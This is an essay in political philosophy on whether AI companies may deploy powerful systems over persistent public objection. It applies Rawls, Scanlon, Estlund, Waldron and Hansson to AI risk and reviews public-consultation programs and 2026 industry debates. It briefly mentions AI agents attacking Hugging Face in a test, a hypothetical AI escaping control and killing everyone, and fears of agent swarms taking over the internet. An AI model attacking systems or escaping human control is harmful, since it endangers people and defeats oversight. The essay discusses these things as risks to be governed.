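The philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens who will never agree about religion or morality can rightly live under the same laws. His liberal principle of legitimacy, which appears in *Political Liberalism* and is quoted in *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political*, allows political power only under a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse". In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) adds that people who propose terms must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as equals, and not because someone has dominated or manipulated them. His example is Michael Servetus, whom Calvin wanted to burn for heresy. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but Calvin could not expect him to accept them.

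This test excludes people who reject constitutional democracy or insist on using the law to enforce their own idea of the whole truth, but not religious people as such. Citizens and officials apply it to themselves as a moral duty that no law enforces, and it does not cover churches, universities or the media. A bishop may preach that building a thinking machine is idolatry, but a legislator who votes to ban such machines should have a reason that unbelievers could accept. Rawls thinks that if officials and citizens meet this standard, the majority's law binds even those who believe another law would have been more reasonable.

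T. M. Scanlon's reasonable rejection test is about right and wrong in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formula, under which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject". To apply the test, we take a proposed principle, find the reasons people in each position have for rejecting it, and compare them with other people's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains that only personal reasons count and that they do not add up across people, so preventing any number of mild headaches can't justify letting one person die.

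In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests an agreement, when his theory is about the reasons people have. The theory excludes bad reasons without excluding the people who hold them. He contrasts it with a theory of Gerald Gaus, who tested rules against each person's own values. Under Gaus's theory, one person who thought the poor undeserving could rule out a duty to help them, and Scanlon asks how that respects the people who need help. Under Scanlon's theory, anyone who wants to know whether an act is wrong has to compare the reasons themselves, with no official to decide which ones count. He allows that some questions may have no definite answer.

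Estlund argues that a justification for enforcing a law must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, including qualified views that are mistaken. Even if Christianity were true, atheists could have a qualified objection to forcing schools to teach it. Estlund (2009) writes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, a shorter statement of the theory, that an objection from someone "crazy or vicious" carries no such weight. He also rejects the inference that whoever knows best should be in charge, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. An AI laboratory might understand the risks better than everyone else, but other people could reasonably doubt that it does, so its expertise alone gives it no right to decide for them.

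It is harder to say who decides which views are qualified. If the qualified people decided, any group whose members recognized only one another could certify itself as qualified. Estlund mentions the Branch Davidian sect as a possible example. He concludes that the list of qualified views has to be correct no matter who accepts it. This is consistent, but it doesn't help much in a real dispute, because a company and its critics can each claim to have the correct list.

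### Waldron's case for voting

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, doubts that anyone can settle political disputes by sorting good reasons from bad. Rawls had argued that intelligent and well-meaning people will keep disagreeing about religion and the good life. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) says the same about justice and rights. Two people can both take free speech seriously and disagree about whether it protects racist speech, without either being ignorant or wicked.

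Some people think a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights, but Waldron argues that this rule is useless when people disagree about whether it does. Suppose a parliament licenses an AI system that carries a small risk of disaster. Its opponents say the risk violates their right to life, and its supporters say that life has always involved risks. Applying the rule would only restart the argument. Waldron thinks both sides need a procedure they can accept whichever side is right, and he favors a vote in an elected legislature because it gives each citizen an equal say.

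Waldron's critics point out that people disagree about procedures too. He accepts this but thinks we have to choose a procedure anyway, and that considerations such as fairness and having a voice matter precisely because people disagree. This seems right. But the voter still has to decide how to vote, and the three tests can help her. Waldron objects to a court overriding the legislature, not to a citizen considering whether her reasons are good enough.

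Rawls and Waldron also disagree less than they seem to. By 1997 Rawls accepted that citizens could reasonably hold several conceptions of justice, and that a majority could choose between them.

Waldron's argument assumes a working democracy with equal votes and a real commitment to minority rights, and he says it may fail without them. It gives no support to a company that deploys an AI system without any vote. He also favors a procedure partly because it lets each society settle its own disagreements, but that does little for a society that faces the consequences of another country's vote.

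### Putting other people at risk

Most objections to AI are about harm that may never happen. In 1974, Robert Nozick raised the problem of whether a right not to be killed includes a right not to be exposed to a small chance of death. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why simple answers fail. A right against every risk would stop me from driving through your town and you from heating your house with coal. Everyone would have a veto over everyone else, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

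Requiring permission only for risks above a threshold, such as one in a million, would be simpler, but Nozick pointed out that people who believe in rights think stealing even a penny violates them. Because they set no minimum size for harms that are certain, they have no principled way to set a minimum probability. Asking what people would hypothetically agree to doesn't help either, because some would plan for the worst case and others for the average.

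Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be put at risk and looks for the conditions that override it. It isn't enough for total benefits to exceed total risks, because a polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbors bear all the danger and receive little of the money. But requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would ban cars, since a stranger's driving does nothing for me. It makes more sense to look at the whole exchange, in which I accept the risk from your car and you accept the risk from mine, or I live near a factory that makes your medicine while you live near one that makes my paint.

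Such an exchange can still be unfair. A society might give its lower class all the dangerous jobs and leave its members barely better off than they would be on their own. Hansson therefore allows exposing a person to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this proposal preliminary, and it leaves open who judges what is to her advantage. For example, a company might tell people who refuse its cures that they benefit from them anyway.

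### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome or their losses afterward. Rüger discusses an example from Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

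If we judge the vaccines by their outcomes, we expect the riskier one to leave about 1,000 children dead, and each of them has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralyzed leg, which favors the paralyzing vaccine. We could instead judge them by each child's prospects beforehand. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to every child, so a parent thinking only of her own child would choose it. Frick argues that what is best for each child must be justifiable to all of them. Scanlon originally judged risks by their outcomes, but later changed his mind and credited Frick's argument.

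Rüger objects with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one weak box, made of ordinary glass, and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25 and leave those hostages with disfigurements that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed when the villain shoots at the weak box. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62, compared with about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view now favors letting one person die, although only what we can see has changed.

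Suppose a medical AI helps most patients but fails those with a rare gene. As long as nobody knows this, the company can tell every patient that the system improves her chances. Once a test identifies the people it fails, they have a strong complaint. Frick excuses ignorance only where finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect anyone to spend, so a company could not simply decline to test, though it would still have a reason to hope that the test is expensive.

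*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which judging objections afterward, by outcomes, makes it hard to justify most public policy because somebody nearly always dies, while judging them beforehand, by prospects, starts to look like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that judging by prospects does not explain why victims of ordinary risky practices should be compensated.

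### Two risks with numbers

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, an AI system runs the traffic lights. Each year, it saves every resident 50 hours and exposes each to a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident it causes. For someone with 40 years left to live, one year's risk reduces life expectancy by about 21 minutes. But across the country, about ten people would be expected to die each year, and the chance that nobody dies in a given year is only about one in 22,000.

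Imagine that a company there wants to train a powerful medical AI. Seven million people want it, and each will gain two years of healthy life if it works. The other three million have declined its benefits. The system has a 1 percent chance of escaping control and killing everyone, which would take 40 years of life from each person. On average, each supporter gains about 1.6 years and each person who declined loses 0.4 years, or nearly five months.

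| How to judge the risk | Traffic system | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | Allow | Allow, since the total gain is about 9.9 million years |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Allow | Forbid, since three million people bear the risk and gain nothing |
| Strongest complaint beforehand | Allow | Allow, since a supporter would lose 1.6 years if it stopped and an objector loses 0.4 if it proceeds |
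| Strongest complaint afterward | Forbid, since somebody will almost certainly die to save others time | Forbid if the worst outcome counts in full, but allow if its 1 percent probability reduces the complaint |

The traffic system is the easier case. Forbidding it would also mean forbidding roads, so the table is a reason not to judge risks by the strongest complaint anyone has afterward.

The medical AI case is harder because contractualism, which is supposed to protect individuals from being sacrificed for a larger total, can support the company's position. Only Hansson's rule clearly protects the people who declined, but they can also appeal to Scanlon's claim that people have reason to want security as well as low expected harm. For example, we want to be confident that strangers will stay out of our homes, not just to have few intrusions. People could similarly reject a principle that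 lets others gamble with their lives for benefits they have refused, even if the gamble shortens their lives by only five months on average.

Adding up gains and losses is also less convincing here than it is for traffic. Hansson points out that averages are a good guide to many small accidents because luck evens out. A catastrophe that kills everyone can happen only once, so there are no other cases to balance it.

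### Applying the tests to four objections

Some people object to the terms of a deployment, others to its risks, and others on principle, but that doesn't show how much weight an objection deserves. Four questions help to classify it:

- What would the objector lose, and how likely is the loss?
- Could someone who does not share her religion or philosophy recognize the reason as a good one?
- Does the objection depend on treating other people as inferiors?
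- Is she complaining about what will happen, or about who decided?

The table applies the three tests to objections that people make to AI.

| Objection | Rawls | Scanlon | Estlund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI might cause a catastrophe | Counts, because every citizen has reason to care about survival | Very strong, though perhaps weaker if the probability is low | The developer's assurances are not enough, but a fair vote could authorize the system |
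| AI will destroy my livelihood | Counts, mainly as a reason to guarantee income and opportunity | Strong, if stopping the system would cost nobody else as much | A fair vote could go against the objector |
| Machines must not imitate persons, for religious reasons | Not enough for a ban, but a reason not to force her to use them | Only the burden on her counts | The state may not enforce either side's religious view |
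| Nobody voted for this technology | Counts if basic justice is at stake | A reason to want control, which large benefits might outweigh | Decisive where the state would force people to live under it |

Someone who fears a catastrophe doesn't have to prove that it is likely. Hansson notes that, for non-experts, the main risk may be that the experts are wrong. If a company puts the danger at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that its analysis is mistaken and the real danger is 1 percent, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the company's figure, so a critic can accept the company's calculation and still reject its conclusion.

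A 55-year-old translator who loses her career has a much stronger individual complaint than any customer who would save 30 dollars. Scanlon would not let a million such savings outweigh her complaint, though they might under a vote or a cost-benefit analysis. But he judges general principles, and a principle that let any worker veto any labor-saving machine would have kept most people poor, including most workers. The translator can more reasonably reject a principle that allows the machine and leaves her with nothing.

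The weight of the religious objection varies most from test to test. Someone who thinks a talking machine mocks God's creation can't expect unbelievers to accept that as a reason for a ban. She could also argue that such machines deceive lonely people, and Rawls would allow her to give that reason alongside her religious ones. An enthusiast who wants superintelligence because he thinks creating greater minds is humanity's destiny faces the same limit, since others may reasonably reject that doctrine. Waldron would leave both to argue and vote, and the resulting law would settle the matter for now.

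For Estlund, the complaint that nobody voted is powerful because nobody has authority over others without a justification. He says that people who wrongly refuse to accept a fair institution, such as a jury system, can be bound by it anyway, but he does not extend this to invasive acts. A developer therefore can't use the argument to justify putting an objector's life at risk. The complaint is weaker against most consumer products. Nobody voted for email or the refrigerator, and a company that sells a chatbot is not commanding anyone. The complaint becomes serious when people can't avoid the system or its dangers.

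### People who would lose from delay

A patient with a fatal illness may object just as strongly to slowing AI down. If faster development would give her a 20 percent chance of a cure in time, a pause takes that chance away. Faster development might also let other people escape poverty sooner. These objectors did not consent to the delay. A government that bans AI development is using force, so Rawls and Estlund would require it to give reasons that the objectors could accept.

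The strength of the complaint depends on what AI would achieve and how much the delay would reduce the risk. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. With eight billion people at risk, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000. If AI would prevent nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, as an optimist might think, the reduction would have to be about 0.75 percentage points. On either estimate, a delay in which nobody made the system safer would lose lives and save none.

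If we compare individual complaints instead of totals, the patient has the strongest one. Without the gamble, she loses a 20 percent chance of survival, while with it everyone else faces only a 1 percent chance of death. Judging complaints by people's prospects could therefore justify risking the whole human race for a single patient, which few people would accept. Scanlon's emphasis on general principles offers a way to avoid this conclusion. A principle that allowed such a gamble whenever one patient stood to gain more than anyone else stood to lose would allow it many times. After 69 gambles, the chance that one had ended in catastrophe would be about 50 percent. Each person would bear the risk of every gamble but would probably need a cure only once or twice.

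Adams (2001) asked whether there are any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If the patient can reasonably reject a pause and her neighbor can reasonably reject the risk, there may be none, and then no act would be wrong under Scanlon's formula. Scanlon responds by comparing their reasons. The patient has a strong objection, but she can reasonably reject the pause only if her reasons are sufficient given what her neighbor would face without it. In a close case, the comparison may not give a definite answer.

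### Whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die, and this could break the tie in favor of caution. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave an example in 1967 that fits AI well. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, although she thought it may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs all of it.

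A developer who might kill bystanders while looking for a cure is in a similar position to the hospital, with two differences. The first is that the fumes are certain to kill, whereas the AI system probably won't harm anyone, and a strict rule against imposing risks would bring back Nozick's problem. The second is that a ban stops other people from helping. If I stop a stranger from throwing a rope to a drowning man, I share responsibility for his death.

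But I may stop the stranger if his rescue would endanger people on the bank. The distinction therefore supports restricting a developer whose own work creates a serious risk for others, but not blocking a safe medical system because an unpopular company made it.

The fact that a pause can be reversed is a weaker reason for pausing than it first seems. Scanlon's test counts only individuals' reasons, and a patient who dies during a pause loses as much as she would in a catastrophe. Her death is just as irreversible, and being able to end the pause later doesn't help her. Reversibility matters more on Waldron's view, because people who lose a vote on a pause can still campaign to end it.

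This modestly favors a pause that people can end and use to learn something. It gives much less support to an indefinite ban, or to a pause that lets a more reckless developer deploy first.

### What persistence shows

People often see an objection that lasts through years of argument as wise if they agree with it and stubborn if they don't. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide while the company seeking to sell it pressed her for a decision. She wanted better evidence that it was safe, and doctors then found that it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Some opponents of childhood vaccines have persisted by changing their objection. When large studies found no link between the measles vaccine and autism, they blamed a preservative, and later the number of vaccines.

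Kelsey had said what evidence she needed, and a safe drug could have provided it. The vaccine opponents kept their conclusion and changed their reasons. An objector to AI is more convincing if she says in advance what would change her mind and sticks to it. Developers should meet the same standard. A company is also being stubborn if it promises to stop when its model shows a certain dangerous ability, then raises the limit once the model shows it.

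Persistence is evidence that an objection is sound only if sound objections survive scrutiny more often than unsound ones. Suppose an objection is as likely to be sound as not, and that after a fair hearing 80 percent of people with sound objections would keep them, compared with 40 percent of people with unsound ones. Learning that someone kept her objection then raises the chance that it is sound from 50 to 67 percent. By contrast, perhaps 95 percent of principled objectors would hold firm whether they were right or wrong, so their persistence shows that they are sincere but hardly bears on whether they are correct.

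An objection can be sound and still carry little weight, as when a careful, well-informed person is right about a minor nuisance. A translator who will lose her career to AI has a weighty objection even if she refuses to listen to any argument about it. An objection also keeps its weight when people get tired of making it. Someone who stops protesting because she sees no chance of winning has only acquiesced, and she faces the same risk as before.

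## Whether AI developers may go ahead over persistent objection

Weighing an objection does not settle who may go ahead when the objector still says no. Suppose a parliament licenses a powerful AI system although a tenth of the country thinks nobody should build it. Even if parliament may overrule that tenth, it doesn't follow that a company could have done so without parliament.

A political community may sometimes overrule objectors. Most democratic theorists think a vote to deploy authorizes the deployment for objectors too if they had an equal vote and a fair hearing, keep their basic rights, and can campaign to reverse the decision. But the vote authorizes it only for that community's own members, and the case for overruling objectors is weaker when the harm is irreversible.

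People who object to an AI company's decision can't vote against its directors, and closing their accounts won't protect them if the system endangers people who don't use it. *AGI and Democracy*, the Harvard Ash Center essay that called for a democratic greenlight, adds that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that money will determine its agenda whatever its corporate structure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, naming AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but the public does not choose the trustees.

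A company can legitimately proceed over objections if a body entitled to decide for the people at risk authorizes the deployment, or if the deployment wrongs nobody and so needs no permission. People who think talking machines are sinful have no right to stop their neighbors from using a translation app, however long they object, just as people who think wine is sinful have no right to close a vineyard. The app may even harm the maker of an older product by taking its customers, without wronging that maker.

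*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when they can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. The translation app hardly meets these conditions, while training a system that might escape human control meets all of them. One of the paper's examples is deciding what safety thresholds a more capable model must meet before release.

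### What legal permission establishes

The simplest argument for going ahead is that no law forbids it. In a free country people don't need a permit for every new thing they make. Voters have had plenty of time to change that rule if they dislike it, and legislators know about AI. A company that held back out of respect for objectors would give them a veto they had failed to win in elections.

This argument establishes that the company commits no crime and that objectors may not break into its data centers. It is also enough for most ordinary products, because legislators wrote the general rules on fraud, negligence and defective goods with such products in mind. It is much weaker for a danger that no legislature has voted on. The silence of Simmons's board members counted as agreement to the new meeting day because the chairman had asked them and given them time to object, whereas Congress's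 silence may only show how hard it is to pass a law.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years that Congress can take to act. If he is right, a gap in the law is a sign of slow legislators rather than of their approval.

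### Himmelreich's case for existing institutions

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks existing institutions should nevertheless make these decisions. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he opposes the demand that more people take a more direct part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand is poorly justified, since no special need for legitimacy supports it, and that it duplicates structures that already govern technology, uses up resources, and is morally shortsighted. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

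This argument is persuasive for many uses of AI. An agency that has enforced discrimination law for decades knows more about unfair hiring than 40 people who meet for two weekends, and it can fine an employer. Broad participation also favors people with free time. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions. But even if the paper is right, it doesn't follow that companies should run the democratic procedures.

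His point about legitimacy is harder to accept for high-stakes deployments, because a company that exposes people to a serious risk of death needs a justification that they could accept. This holds even if, as one could argue in his defense, only those who govern others need a special right to do so and a company writing software governs nobody.

The claim that participation is redundant depends on whether existing institutions actually make the decision. In the United States in late 2026, they did so only in part. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"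 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

State laws do bind AI developers, but they mainly require disclosure. Amodei describes the laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Only California's was in force by early December 2026. A developer that publishes its safety plan and reports serious incidents has complied, even if most people who read the plan strongly object to it.

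The federal government also clears some models informally. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for officials to examine top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

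Officials who can stop a release are a real check on companies, and elected leaders appoint them. But when they clear a model, the public can't tell which risks they examined, what standard they applied or whether they considered any objection, so the clearance is weak authorization at best. It also comes too late for dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

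Amodei wants Congress to go further, with rules modeled on aviation that would require outside testing for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and let the government block or reverse a release. If Congress passed such a law after open debate, a company that met its standards would have a much better claim to authorization. People who object to AI on religious grounds would still have lost the vote, but they could try to reverse it.

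If existing institutions are the right place to decide, as Himmelreich argues, a company can't cite his argument as a reason to go ahead before those institutions have decided.

### The claim that most people support it

A developer could argue that a majority wants the technology and a minority shouldn't hold everyone else back, but executives seldom say this about the most powerful systems, where it would contradict the polls. Open Magazine reported that after the accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence. His remark suggests he thought the companies didn't yet have it. Amodei rejects the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs better marketing. He says people are worried because they correctly see real risks, and he calls their concern "democratic accountability working as it should".

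If 70 percent of Americans came to favor building superintelligence, Congress would have a strong reason to permit it. A company would still need that permission, just as a chemical firm needs a permit to build a plant even if most of the town supports it. The permit process gives neighbors a hearing, lets officials attach conditions and makes someone answerable for the result. A favorable poll does none of this, and it leaves out people in other countries who would share the danger.

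### What companies have done to consult the public

Developers can also say that they listened. Several companies have made serious attempts to consult the public. A company that asks people what they want and changes its product in response treats them with more respect than one that doesn't, and it may learn something its staff would have missed.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic kept statements that both of the opinion groups it found among the voters supported, merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause, on respect for the rights of disabled people, in training a model that it released.

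Choosing statements that both groups liked is a sensible way to find common ground, but it gave a view held by a small minority almost no chance of becoming a rule, however strongly its supporters felt. Because the exercise was about how a chatbot should behave, people who thought Anthropic should not build one had no effective way to register that objection.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, also from 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to experiment with ways for the public to help set rules for AI. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being.

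OpenAI's later work was closer to its products. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should answer sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found that people largely agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI revised some passages and decided which of their suggestions to leave out. The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents followed that November, again with no commitment to adopt the results.

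Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such programs, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process. It is modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Ovadya and colleagues assigned levels to Anthropic's and Meta's programs themselves. The table puts OpenAI's survey on the same level as those programs because OpenAI chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

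| Level | What the public controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since the company decides alone | Most decisions to train or release a model |
| 1 | Advice, when the company wants it and on the company's questions | Collective Constitutional AI, Meta's Community Forums, OpenAI's 2025 survey |
| 2 | A complete decision that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules set beforehand | Collective Constitutional AI, if Anthropic had set such rules |
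| 3 | A binding decision, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject | Collective Constitutional AI, if Anthropic had promised to adopt the result |
| 4 | Binding decisions that start automatically when a stated condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
| 5 | Also when and how such decisions take place | No example given |

The Oversight Board, a body of outside members that reviews Meta's removal of posts, shows that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions. However, the board's advice on Meta's general policies is only at level 1 of the scale. The scale also doesn't measure whether a body represents the public, which Meta did not design the board to do.

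None of the AI programs went beyond advice. *AGI and Democracy* argues that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the input has already set the agenda and decided where input is welcome. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, also criticizes companies for using the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance. It opens with a 1950s toy laboratory containing real uranium, which gave many people access to the material but no say in how the country used nuclear technology.

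Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving everything to governments because companies have the relevant facts and can act faster, some governments are themselves undemocratic, and AI's risks cross borders. These are good reasons for companies to experiment with sharing decisions. Ovadya and colleagues also acknowledge that sharing some decisions may harm a company less than regulation or lost public trust would, which helps explain why companies might offer advice panels and stop there.

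Moving up the scale would not fully solve the problem either. A company can hand over only the power it rightfully has. It is always free not to build something, so it can let a panel of citizens make a binding decision to stop. But if the company has no right to expose the world to a serious risk, a panel it appoints can't create that right by voting yes. A binding company panel could therefore protect objectors, but it could not authorize a dangerous deployment over their objections unless a legislature or a treaty gave it that power.

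### The claim that the objectors are mistaken

Some objections rest on factual errors, and a developer may know the facts better than anyone. Amodei (2026) applies this argument to risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them and whether they hold back when something seems wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risks can be very small with the right choices, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

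Amodei is surely right that the risk depends on what people do, so anyone who objects that "AI will probably kill everyone" also needs to explain why precautions would fail. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everybody does their job. Many objectors doubt that people can do that job in time.

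Some of the doubters know the industry well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A company can't dismiss his objection as ignorant, though his experience doesn't prove him right.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's confidence. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) pointed out that Amodei concedes that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His promise to stop has the same weakness, because Anthropic would decide when the condition had been met. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access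 who verify safety practices and report incidents. This makes its statements more believable.

Even a perfect safety record would satisfy only some objectors. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a mind that surpasses humanity has a moral objection that doesn't depend on the probability of harm. A company that is right about the facts has a good case to put to a legislature, but it still needs permission to go ahead, just as doctors must ask before they operate even though they usually know more than their patients.

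### The claim that the benefits are worth it

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives personal reasons for urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He says that not building AI would deprive humanity of such benefits. Anyone who wants to stop AI owes a justification to the people it would have saved, and distaste is a weak one.

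The law sometimes lets people override another person's refusal for the sake of a large benefit. In a Minnesota case decided in 1910, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw the ship against the dock, damaging the dock. The court held that the crew had been right to stay but that the ship's owner had to pay for the damage. The crew had no time to ask a legislature, and they risked only property. Those excuses don't apply to a company that plans a training run months ahead, with possible consequences for everyone.

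The benefits also have to be compared with a realistic alternative, such as a cure that arrives two years later under public rules. Some patients would die in the meantime, but later patients would still benefit. Amodei now accepts such a delay, writing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. So by his own estimate, the benefits support building AI eventually and carefully. They don't justify a company choosing the date, or the acceptable level of danger, for people who said no.

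### The claim that rivals would build it anyway

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also argues that several companies can build powerful AI whether or not his own company, Anthropic, exists, so objectors would face the risk anyway. A careful company can publish its safety methods and push the others to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

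If this is true, it is the best argument a developer has, because it appeals to the objector's own safety. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without the company and 8 percent with it. The objector is then safer because the company ignored her. But Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the extra speed adds three percentage points, her risk rises to 11 percent and the argument fails. Nobody can measure either effect well, and the company stands to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if each of five companies believes it is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

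The argument has less force against people who object on principle. A doctor who thinks executions are wrong can refuse to take part in one, and she would not accept a colleague's willingness to step in as an excuse for doing it. The danger that an authoritarian state might dominate the world is a matter of national security. Democracies let their governments make national security decisions, so this part of the argument supports asking the government for permission.

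The argument that powerful AI is inevitable is even weaker. Quartz quotes Amodei calling its arrival "both turbulent and inevitable". *AGI and Democracy* argues that AGI is a choice, and points to human cloning as a technology that people decided to hold back. Cloning was easier to hold back because it offered no military advantage and little profit. Still, a company that helps drive the race to build powerful AI can't treat that race as beyond its influence.

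### The September call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents might do. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

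Dario Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to give outside evaluators access too (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk also endorsed the call. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic.

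Palihapitiya's suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies would benefit from rules that kept others from catching up. But a proposal can serve the interests of those who make it and still be good. On the same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national testing law that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's.

The episode weakens the claim that rivals leave a company no choice, since the heads of three of the leading American companies said publicly that they wanted to go slower. American AI companies could race without the government's permission, but they needed it to slow down together, because competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back as illegal. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for this reason.

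Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. He is right about the time, but a say in how people use a technology is less than a say in whether companies build it. His plan also gives evaluators and governments specific roles while leaving the public's undefined. Evaluators can report that a company broke its own safety rules, but they can't accept the remaining risk on other people's behalf.

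### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

Two months later, the executives were arguing about whether people should ever let AI systems govern. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25), Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though he said not everyone there welcomed it.

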